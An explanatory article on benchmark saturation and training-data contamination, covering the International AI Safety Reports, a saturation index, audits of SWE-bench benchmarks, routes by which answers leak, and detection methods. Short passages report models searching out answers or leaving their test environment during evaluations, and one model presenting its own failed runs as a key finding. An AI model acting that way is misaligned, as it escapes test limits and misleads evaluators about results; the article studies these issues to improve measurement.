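# Benchmark saturation and training-data contamination as limits on measuring AI capabilities

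## What benchmark scores are for, and what the 2025 report found missing

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The tasks can be chemistry exam questions, competition mathematics problems, or bugs to fix in real software. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress over the years, and governments check them for signs that a model could help someone do something dangerous.

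Two problems weaken benchmark scores as evidence of ability. The first is saturation. Models often reach the top of a benchmark's scale within a few years of its release, and it can then no longer distinguish the best of them. The second is contamination, which occurs when test questions, answers or closely related material get into a model's training data, so that its score overstates its ability.

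### How testers produce a score

GPQA Diamond, for example, is a collection of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its makers wanted questions that people without doctoral-level expertise in the subject would get wrong even with internet access. A tester gives the model one question at a time with four possible answers and checks its choice against a key. The score is the percentage of correct choices, so blind guessing earns about 25%. On mathematics benchmarks, the tester usually compares the model's final answer with the right one, and on programming benchmarks, automatic checks run on the model's code.

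A benchmark score depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), a survey of the science that 96 experts wrote for governments, success on a test depends heavily on which examples the tester picks and how they word the instructions. In one study it cites, adding obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school word problems cut the accuracy of an early version of OpenAI's o1 model by 17.5%. Another study covers 16 techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as better prompts and access to software tools. These improved models about as much as a fivefold increase in initial training resources would, generally using less than 1% of the computing power. Two testers can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

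### Why test questions must stay out of the training data

Developers train a language model by running huge quantities of text through it and adjusting its internal settings, called weights, until it predicts that text well. They want the model to handle questions it has never seen, and a test measures this ability only if its questions are new to the model. If the model has already seen them, one that has learned chemistry and one that has only memorized the answers will get the same score.

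Keeping test data separate from training data used to be easy. Researchers split a single dataset in two, trained on one part and tested on the other. Separation now takes deliberate work, because the leading models of 2023 learned from several trillion words of text, much of it from the internet, where researchers also publish their benchmarks.

Researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic word problems, to closely match GSM8K, an older and widely used set. A model that can do the arithmetic should score about the same on both, but accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research. The new problems were no harder, so the most likely explanation is that the affected models had been trained on some of the old problems or close copies of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures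 in AI evaluation, counts both as contamination.

Saturation makes it hard to tell strong models apart. If one model gets 97 out of 100 questions right and another gets 98, the one-question difference could easily be luck, and a third model much stronger than both can score at most two points higher than the second. Something like this has happened to undergraduate-level tests in subjects such as chemistry and law. The 2025 report put the best systems above 92% on these tests. Its successor, the International AI Safety Report (2026), put them above 90%, a similar score despite the marked improvement it describes in mathematics, coding and science over the same year.

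Saturation and contamination are separate problems. A benchmark can saturate without any leak because models get better, and a model can score badly on a benchmark even after seeing some of the answers. But leaked questions raise scores, so a contaminated benchmark reaches its ceiling sooner. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the politics of measuring AI, adds that most of the useful information left in such a benchmark comes from the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked. If a model can recall the answers to 60 questions out of 100, only the other 40 measure its skill, and the overall score doesn't show which 40 those are.

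### Why governments need the measurements

The International AI Safety Report gathers existing research and does not recommend policies. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before another summit in Paris.

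Section 1.2 of the 2025 report, on current capabilities, starts from the position that existing governance frameworks and commitments rely on measuring precisely what AI can do, and that this is hard because capabilities are a "moving target". Some companies and governments have drawn up rules that call for extra safeguards when new evidence of a risk emerges. Other rules require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Both kinds of rules depend on establishing what the model can do. The report mentions one major company that raised its estimate of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium" after advances in tests of scientific reasoning and programming.

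Saturation and contamination lead to different errors in such decisions. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which is likely to cause a false alarm or misplaced trust in a model that then fails at real work. Saturation is worse for anyone watching for danger, because a saturated test gives nearly the same score to a model at the threshold and one far beyond it. A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because results depend so much on how the tester prompts the model.

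Scores on GPQA Diamond rose quickly in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 report, using data from the research group Epoch AI, gives 33% for OpenAI's GPT-4 in June 2023, 49% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 70% for o1-preview in September 2024. The last score matched that of experts with a doctorate in the field of each question. Part of o1-preview's gain came from writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. After the writing closed on 5 December 2024, but before the report was published, OpenAI announced test results for its next model, o3, and Bengio added a note at the front with scores well above those in the chapters.

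### Three gaps in the evidence

Section 1.2 ends with a list of what was missing, including a comprehensive index of AI capabilities that stays up to date. Evidence becomes outdated as new models appear and developers find ways to get more out of old ones, and anyone who wants the whole picture has to assemble it from scattered academic and company papers. Bengio's note on o3 is a fair example. Saturation makes an index harder to maintain, because old benchmarks stop registering progress among the most capable models. Its maintainers have to add harder tests and work out how the new scores compare with the old ones.

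Another entry in the International AI Safety Report is that evaluations of AI capabilities "often do not replicate on new data". The report proposes running them on large, diverse datasets that grow over time. This is the entry closest to contamination, but its source, a paper by Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) in *Position*, criticises experimental practice across machine learning. The paper does not re-test any language model, so it does not show that language models fail when given fresh questions.

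Herrmann and colleagues collect many published results that later studies could not confirm. In 2018, for instance, researchers found that a standard older design of language network outperformed more recent ones when it was properly set up. A 2019 review of clinical prediction found no advantage for machine learning over logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. Herrmann and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how researchers compare methods. Most comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new method, whose inventors know it better than its rivals and have good reason to want it to do best. One study of survival prediction found that almost any method could take almost any rank, depending on the choice of datasets and measures. A more basic problem is that nobody has defined the population of datasets that a benchmark is supposed to sample, so it is unclear how far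 a result on one collection should carry over to another.

All this gives good reason to distrust a single published score, but it is little evidence of how often language models do worse on new questions, or by how much. Herrmann and colleagues admit that they do not know what share of machine-learning research fails to replicate. They do make the related point that researchers who keep adjusting their methods against the same benchmark can end up fitting its quirks, so that scores rise faster than ability even if no answers have leaked.

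The remaining gap on the 2025 report's list was the lack of common standards for measuring "uplift", meaning how much better someone does a task with AI than with the tools they already had. Researchers run such tests, but the details often stay confidential when the task relates to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Public results vary widely. The report cites studies of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that found productivity gains from 8% to 56%. Better ordinary benchmarks would not close this gap, because even a test with no leaked questions and plenty of room for higher scores would still measure the model working alone.

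### What the 2025 report says about high scores

The list in Section 1.2 includes neither saturation nor contamination. The International AI Safety Report covers both in Section 1.3, on capabilities in the coming years. That section describes MATH, a benchmark of mathematical word problems that range from primary-school level to problems that challenge winners of international competitions. AI systems scored around 5% when the benchmark appeared in 2021. Three years later, o1 scored 94.8%, as good as a human gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The report rightly presents this score as evidence of rapid progress, but it also left later models only about five points to gain.

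The same section later notes that in some cases developers had trained models on the solutions to benchmarks, and that these models scored well on the test but did poorly at the same task in practice. This is contamination, although the passage doesn't call it that, and both of the 2023 papers cited for it have "data contamination" in their titles. The passage does not give the number of models affected or the size of the effect.

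The 2025 report also notes that some models had done well on reasoning and mathematics problems whose solutions were not in their training data. It cites the GSM1k study, which also found that scores dropped by up to 8% on new questions. A model that relied entirely on recall would have lost nearly all of its score. Systems had also reached medal level at recent International Olympiads in mathematics and computer science, where the organisers set new problems each year. The report sensibly concludes that evidence of memorisation does not rule out reasoning, since both can occur in the same model. The practical question for anyone reading a benchmark score is how much of it the model would keep on new questions, and the answer will vary by model and benchmark.

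### What changed in the 2026 edition

The second edition, from February 2026, is more direct. Section 1.2 names data contamination, explains that it can inflate scores by rewarding memorised answers, and adds that most developers do not track or disclose it. It still says only that many models "may" have learned from benchmark data. That caution is understandable, because settling the matter would require the training data, and companies usually limit what they reveal about it. They have some legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. An outsider who doubts a score therefore usually cannot check it against the training data.

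The 2026 edition treats contamination as one cause of a larger "evaluation gap", in which AI systems tend to do better in tests before release than in real use. Outdated tests, narrow tasks and tidy laboratory conditions also contribute. In one study, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, produced working code that still needed considerable human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. The benchmarks did not measure the behaviour that changed, so removing every contaminated question would not have revealed the problem.

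The 2026 edition retains the 2025 report's list of gaps in altered form. There is still no single, continuously updated account of what AI can do, and the 2026 edition describes itself as a static snapshot. It replaces the entry on replication with the broader complaint that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance. There is more evidence on uplift, but it is mixed. Many studies found that AI helps people work faster, but in one study experienced programmers were 19% slower on complex tasks with AI, while believing that it had sped them up. Another found that a model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well a person and the model perform together.

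The International AI Safety Report names and briefly defines saturation in a later chapter, on risk management. A benchmark is saturated when many models score close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes strongly between them. The report also notes there that companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and similar tests when making highly consequential decisions about releasing a model.

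## How benchmarks saturate

The 2026 report calls a benchmark saturated when many models score close to the maximum, but doesn't specify how close. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, under which the best models must be statistically indistinguishable and their scores must be approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the best models are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may still get measurably different scores on it. The definition doesn't refer to human performance, since two models can both outperform people and still differ measurably.

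### An index of saturation

To turn this into a number, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best models on a benchmark and compare the gap between the first and the fifth with the gap that luck could produce. Every score has some luck in it, because another set of questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures how large that luck typically is. For a model that answers a fraction s of the questions correctly, it is roughly

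SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / N )

Here N is the effective size of the test. It would normally be the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root, N = n^0.5, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. The benchmarks in their sample range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with full counts the largest would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever be classified as saturated.

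With s₁ as the best score and s₅ as the fifth-best, the calculation continues:

SE(gap) = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/N + s₅(1 − s₅)/N )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap measured in standard errors. The index equals 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.9 or more very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything below 0.01 very low.

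Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. The result depends heavily on N:

| | Square root (N = 20) | Full count (N = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 9.5 points | 2.1 points |
| R | 0.42 | 1.89 |
| Saturation index | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Band | High | Low |

The same five models on the same test produce opposite verdicts. Even the "low" verdict is misleading, because an R of 1.89 is below 1.96, the paper's own cut-off for telling two models apart with 95% confidence. An R of 1.96 gives an index of about 0.02, so nearly the whole "low" band covers benchmarks that fail to separate the first model from the fifth.

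Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices affected the results. When they counted every question in full, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The order of the benchmarks, from most to least saturated, changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). The index is therefore reasonable for comparing benchmarks but poor for counting how many are saturated.

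The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues rarely had a good estimate of a benchmark's true ceiling, so they used the best score so far instead, and the formula does not measure the distance to 100%. On a 400-question test where the top five models score between 30% and 31%, the index is above 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that a new kind of model can make such a benchmark useful again.

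### Results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mostly from developers' own reports and widely cited papers. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, nearly half. That share is a loose estimate because benchmarks easily change bands.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The paper emphasizes age, but this raw trend was not statistically significant. But in a regression that includes all the benchmarks' features, age and test size have the most consistent effects. The figure for young benchmarks is arguably more striking, since those that were saturated had stopped separating the best models within two years.

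Larger tests took longer to saturate. This is partly because the index formula includes the number of questions, so if two benchmarks have identical scores, the larger one automatically gets the lower index. Using more questions is still good practical advice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a large difference. Even a solid finding would not show that secrecy fails to prevent contamination, because benchmarks can saturate without a leak.

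Benchmarks in several languages appeared to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference. Open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones. Questions curated by experts seemed to last longer than others at comparable ages, but the groups differed too much in age for a firm conclusion.

### Faulty tasks and the noise ceiling

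Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, including wrong answers and unclear questions. Such faults create a noise ceiling, the highest score a correct solver could get. If the answer key to a 100-question test has ten errors, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90. A model that scores 95 must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key.

OpenAI found this problem in two coding benchmarks in 2026. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a fix. Hidden automatic tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and removed the faulty ones they found. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the top score had risen only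 from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the bug but picks another name fails. The faulty tasks make up about 82, or 16%, of the whole benchmark's tasks, which puts the noise ceiling near 84%, only about three points above the top score. The estimate is rough because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved consistently.

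A model that has seen the original fix can still pass a faulty task. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention. The model had apparently learned of it from the software's later release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fixes or exact task wording for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

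In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this second audit, in which an automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of software engineers judged 249 broken.

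Subtracting the tasks with misleading or incomplete instructions, or with overly strict tests, puts the noise ceiling at about 76% on either team's count. Subtracting every broken task would put it near 70%, but the remaining broken tasks have tests that check too little, so correct fixes pass them along with incomplete ones. The best model had already scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least two dozen of the tasks with faulty instructions or overly strict tests. It may have worked out the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or remembered them from training. The audit does not establish which, though the difference matters to a buyer comparing coding tools.

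These two benchmarks are probably not unusual. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight more benchmarks in October. It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

### The dispute over what fast saturation shows

One view is that models saturate benchmarks because they have learned to do the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues accept that this can happen, and consider saturation a good sign when the benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined skill. In a strong recent example, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way around unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, called the result a substantive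 advance and noted that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Efficiency is measured separately, so it provides evidence beyond the nearly perfect score. However, Kamradt's comment comes from OpenAI's launch material, which is unlikely to include sceptical views.

Benchmarks may also saturate because developers keep tuning their models to a fixed target, the problem Herrmann and colleagues raised. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. They add that benchmark makers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do and favour tasks that are easy to grade, so a model can do well on the test and still struggle with the job. Akhtar and colleagues also lean towards tuning as the explanation, since developers have had more years to tune models to older benchmarks.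 But they concede that their data cannot establish the cause. Older benchmarks have also been used to test more generations of better models, which would produce the same pattern without any tuning.

Others put the blame on the test's resolution. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only to models near that level. Spreading the questions over many levels widens the range, but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisy. *The Benchmark Ceiling* expresses a similar idea as a formula for how well one question separates the best models:

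d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ peaks when the two are equal and falls on either side, because all models pass very easy questions and fail very hard ones. The variable z, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how predictable leaks or deliberate tuning have made the question. When c has risen well past the difficulty of most questions, the benchmark hardly separates models any more.

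These explanations are compatible, and a rising score alone cannot show how much each contributes, but further testing can. Models that have mastered a skill should do about as well on new tasks of the same kind, while models tuned to one benchmark should do worse. If the old test was too coarse, a larger or harder one should separate models that had tied. Practical use can also provide evidence. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. That task had saturated because the model could do it, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

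### Linking benchmarks on a single scale

When a benchmark saturates, its replacement usually starts with much lower scores, which interrupts the record of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) connects these records by combining 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model's general capability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The same page discloses that Google DeepMind, whose parent company's models are ranked, funded the underlying paper and supplied some of its authors, although Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently.

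The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as C passes D. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from the scores alone. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can share a scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

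The formula also describes saturation. Epoch AI gives the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 145 to 147 on the index should gain about ten percentage points on ARC-AGI, from 48% to 58%, while one that improves from 164 to 166 should gain less than one, because it was already at 98%. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of the same difficulty, has a slope of only 0.08, so its scores change more slowly and it stays useful over a wider range. Going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

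*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the combined benchmark results to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations, such as those that might occur if AI began to automate AI research. Epoch AI found that, at the index's launch, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure based on the length of tasks a model can complete.

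The index still needs benchmarks that have not saturated. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so someone has to keep producing harder tests. The formula also has no separate term for a noise ceiling. If faulty tasks hold every model below 76%, the fitted curve can account for that only by making the benchmark look harder, or its slope shallower, than it is. Epoch AI also warns that the index may overestimate some models because their developers tuned them to benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others.

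A single score also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads with 167 to Astra's 164. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues for replacing the single scale with four separate abilities, partly because no single ranking of difficulty can account for tasks that are trivial for people but hard for AI.

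Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, Hong and colleagues found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models being tested.

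The two developers' next models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index in November. Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the employee standard. A model could therefore lead the index without being able to take over the work. However, the tasks all came from one organisation, and the October round had only 11, so results might differ at another workplace.

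## How test answers reach a model, and how this is detected

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five routes by which a test answer can reach a model and sorts them by the safeguard each one gets past. One of the five is what most people picture as contamination, a test file that ended up in the training data.

### Five routes to an answer

In the familiar form of direct contamination, a web crawl collects the original test questions and answers. Translated and partly reworded copies also count, because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented those leaks.

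Derivative contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the source material for a test question. For example, researchers might write a private test of clinical genetics from case reports published on the web. Even if the test never leaks, a model trained on those reports may reproduce an answer from them instead of working it out. SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness because its bug fixes were already public in the software projects they came from.

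Temporal contamination occurs when the answer became known after the events in the question but before the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. For example, a test might ask which gene causes a disease, given only the evidence available before the discovery. A model trained on text written after the discovery can recall the gene. If the question is new, searching the training data for its wording would find nothing.

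Distributional contamination occurs when a model has seen so many questions of the same pattern that it can answer a new one without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. It does not depend on any particular fact. Angulo and colleagues give the example of models that score highly on newly written word problems but often fail when a tester renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

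The remaining route is acquired contamination, in which the model finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web.

Keeping a test set private prevents only direct leaks. This is partly true by definition, because Angulo and colleagues call a leak direct if secrecy would have prevented it. Even if the genetics questions are secret, the case reports are still on the web, the discovery is still in the training data, and the model can still recognize a familiar pattern. Secrecy also gives some protection during the test, because a model cannot look up an answer key that nobody has posted, though it can still find the documents the questions came from.

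Whether earlier exposure matters depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that has already read the case reports has an unfair advantage on a test of diagnostic reasoning, but reading them is a legitimate way to prepare for a test of medical knowledge.

### Answers found during the test

An AI agent with a web browser can search for a test question and find a page that contains the benchmark and its answers. Using a benchmark published after the model's training cutoff doesn't prevent this, because the agent can find it just as easily. Sometimes the answer is already in the test environment. Some coding tests have included a project's version history that contained the later fix, and scores fell when researchers restricted access to those later changes. Models have also gone outside their test environment during tests.

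Benchmark makers cannot rule any of this out in advance, because it depends on which tools a model had in a given run and how it used them. The tester has to cut off network access, remove answers from the environment and read the transcripts afterwards. Angulo and colleagues do not count telling the model not to look for answers as a safeguard, because that would work only if the model complied.

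### How much exposure raises a score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effects of direct contamination by training dozens of small language models from scratch, with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set mixed into the training text. The models had 34 million to 344 million weights. Those that had seen ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak would supply.

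The gain came entirely from recall. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to practically zero, the same as for uncontaminated models of this size. Randomness in word choice also disrupted recall. Language models usually pick each next word with some randomness, and raising it from none to a standard level cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by up to a factor of 40 and those of lightly contaminated models by about half.

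Even a single copy had a measurable effect on the models' probabilities. According to a curve fitted to the clean models' results, almost all the contaminated models predicted the text of the test solutions better than any clean model could. That conclusion requires extending the curve far beyond the small models used to fit it, but it suggests that exposure can show up in a model's probabilities well before it affects the score.

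*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, on 2,048 new tasks in Python and the database language SQL. Each task shows a code and four plausible values. A private list determines which value is correct, and nothing in the task reveals it, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess. Singh split the tasks in half and further trained two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different half. For every task, one copy had therefore seen the answer 64 times and the other had never seen it.

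Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the language. In the largest case, accuracy rose from 25%, the level of guessing, to about 36%. These results establish that exposure alone caused the gain, which is hard to show for a commercial model. The figures can't be used as a general correction for contaminated scores, because they depend on settings such as the randomness of the answers and the weight given to the extra training.

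Singh's effect also survived rewording almost intact, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, whereas the effect Schaeffer and colleagues found disappeared. This is probably because the models had to remember different things. A MATH solution can run to hundreds of words, and a model reciting it can make a mistake at any of them. Singh's models had to remember only one link between a code and a value, and that link was the same in every version of the task. A model may therefore be contaminated even if its score does not drop when the benchmark is reworded.

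The effect of exposure can also fade. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025), Bordt and colleagues found that it shrinks on multiple-choice tests when training continues for a long time on fresh text. Schaeffer and colleagues saw something similar on MATH when they trained models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text. Uncontaminated models got better at predicting the test solutions, while heavily contaminated ones got worse. A leak early in a long training run may therefore do little harm. These results are less reassuring about test material that enters near the end, during fine-tuning, as it did with Singh's models.

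### Searching the training data

The simplest way to detect a leak is to search the training data for the test questions. A developer splits each question into short overlapping runs of words, looks for the same runs in the training data, and flags any question with too many matches. Comparing the model's scores on flagged and unflagged questions gives a rough idea of how much the leak changed the results, although the flagged questions may be easier or harder to begin with.

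Searching for test items in the training data requires access to that data, which outsiders rarely have. According to the 2026 safety report, most developers do not disclose contamination themselves. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* covers 30 models, of which only nine came with information about overlap. Four had openly licensed training data that anyone could search, and the developers of the other five published their methods and overlap statistics.

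Text matching also misses test questions that have been reworded. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 13 billion weights reached GPT-4's level on benchmarks after training on such questions. Text matching is also unlikely to detect leaks through the temporal and distributional routes, where there may be no matching text.

### Reading the model's probabilities

Membership inference does without the training data. It means judging from a model's outputs or probabilities whether a given text was part of its training. One well-known method, Min-K%, relies on the fact that unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model. The tester runs the text through the model and records the probability it gave to each token, a word or part of a word, based on the tokens before it. The tester then keeps only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and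 averages their logarithms:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

Here E is the set of least likely tokens. In a ten-token sentence with k = 20, E holds two tokens. The score is about −3.9 if their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, and about −1.4 if they are 0.2 and 0.3. The higher score suggests that the model was trained on the sentence, since even its least likely tokens were fairly predictable.

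A high score can also mean that the text is easy to predict, like a cliché or a standard legal clause. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tested Min-K% on 11 open models whose training data is known. A dataset from the training data scored higher than one from outside it about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Signals from single texts are weak in large models partly because developers often train them on most of the text only about once.

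A deeper objection is that membership inference cannot prove a model was trained on a text, because nobody knows the method's false-positive rate. Measuring that rate would require an otherwise identical model trained without the text, which hardly ever exists. Auditors usually compare against texts written after the training cutoff instead, since the model cannot have seen them. But newer texts also differ in subject and style, so a method may separate old texts from new ones without detecting training.

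### The order test

The order test avoids this problem by comparing the benchmark with shuffled copies of itself. Benchmark files list their questions in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may have learned that order. The tester computes the probability the model gives to the whole file as published, shuffles the questions 99 times, and computes the probability of each shuffled version. If the order of the questions is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the published version the highest probability. If the published version is more probable than all 99 shuffles, p = 0.01.

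The false-positive rate is therefore known, at least for benchmarks whose order is arbitrary. A benchmark sorted by topic or difficulty could produce a positive result without any leak. The method needs the model's probabilities, which major providers increasingly withhold. It also misses many kinds of contamination, including cases where the model saw the questions one at a time or in another order, trained on the source documents, or found answers while taking the benchmark. A positive result shows that the model was trained on the file, but not how much this raised its score.

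### Writing a twin test

A new twin of a benchmark directly measures how contamination affects scores. Testers compare a model's results on the old questions with its results on new ones that match them, as with GSM8K and GSM1k. Anyone who can put questions to a model can run this comparison, but a good twin is expensive to write, and a slightly harder one would make an uncontaminated model look contaminated. Scores may also drop because developers tuned their models to the old benchmark, even if no questions leaked. The comparison can also miss a model that has learned the original's patterns, because a closely matched twin repeats them and the model does equally well on both. To catch this, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of harmless changes before the test, such as new names and numbers, and reporting the scores with and without them.

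### An audit from the outside

In November 2026, Lau and colleagues proposed a form of membership inference that needs only a model's text output. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and asks for the next token, then repeats the request with extracts from three similar documents placed before it. The extracts tend to help when the document is unfamiliar, but more often interfere when it is memorised, so that the model gets wrong a token it would otherwise have predicted correctly. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse.

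For one patent text in a small open model's training data, the extracts spoiled 11 predictions and corrected 2, giving a score of 0.85. For a patent from 2025, which the model could not have seen, they spoiled 1 and corrected 10, giving a score of 0.09. Only about a tenth of positions change, so Lau and colleagues look for promising ones and check 16 per document. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests.

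On the 11 open models, the method ranked seen datasets above unseen ones about 95% of the time, much better than Min-K%, which needs more access to the model. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the seen ones, so differences in style may have helped the method tell them apart.

The results on five leading models were poor. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made the audit unreliable. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models showed no clear difference between texts they had probably seen and texts from 2026. MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark that has been online for years, scored no higher than the new texts on any of the five. These results do not rule out contamination, because strong models predict common text so well that the extracts change very little, leaving the method almost nothing to count. Lau and colleagues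 present this part of the work as exploratory and accept that a model's outputs alone cannot prove what was in its training data.

Further training after the initial stage had little effect on the signal in most of the open models they tested, but none of those was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that detectors do poorly on reasoning models, which include many of the strongest models, whose scores matter most. Singh cites this result as one reason to measure the effect of exposure instead of searching for traces.

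### Giving every model the same preparation

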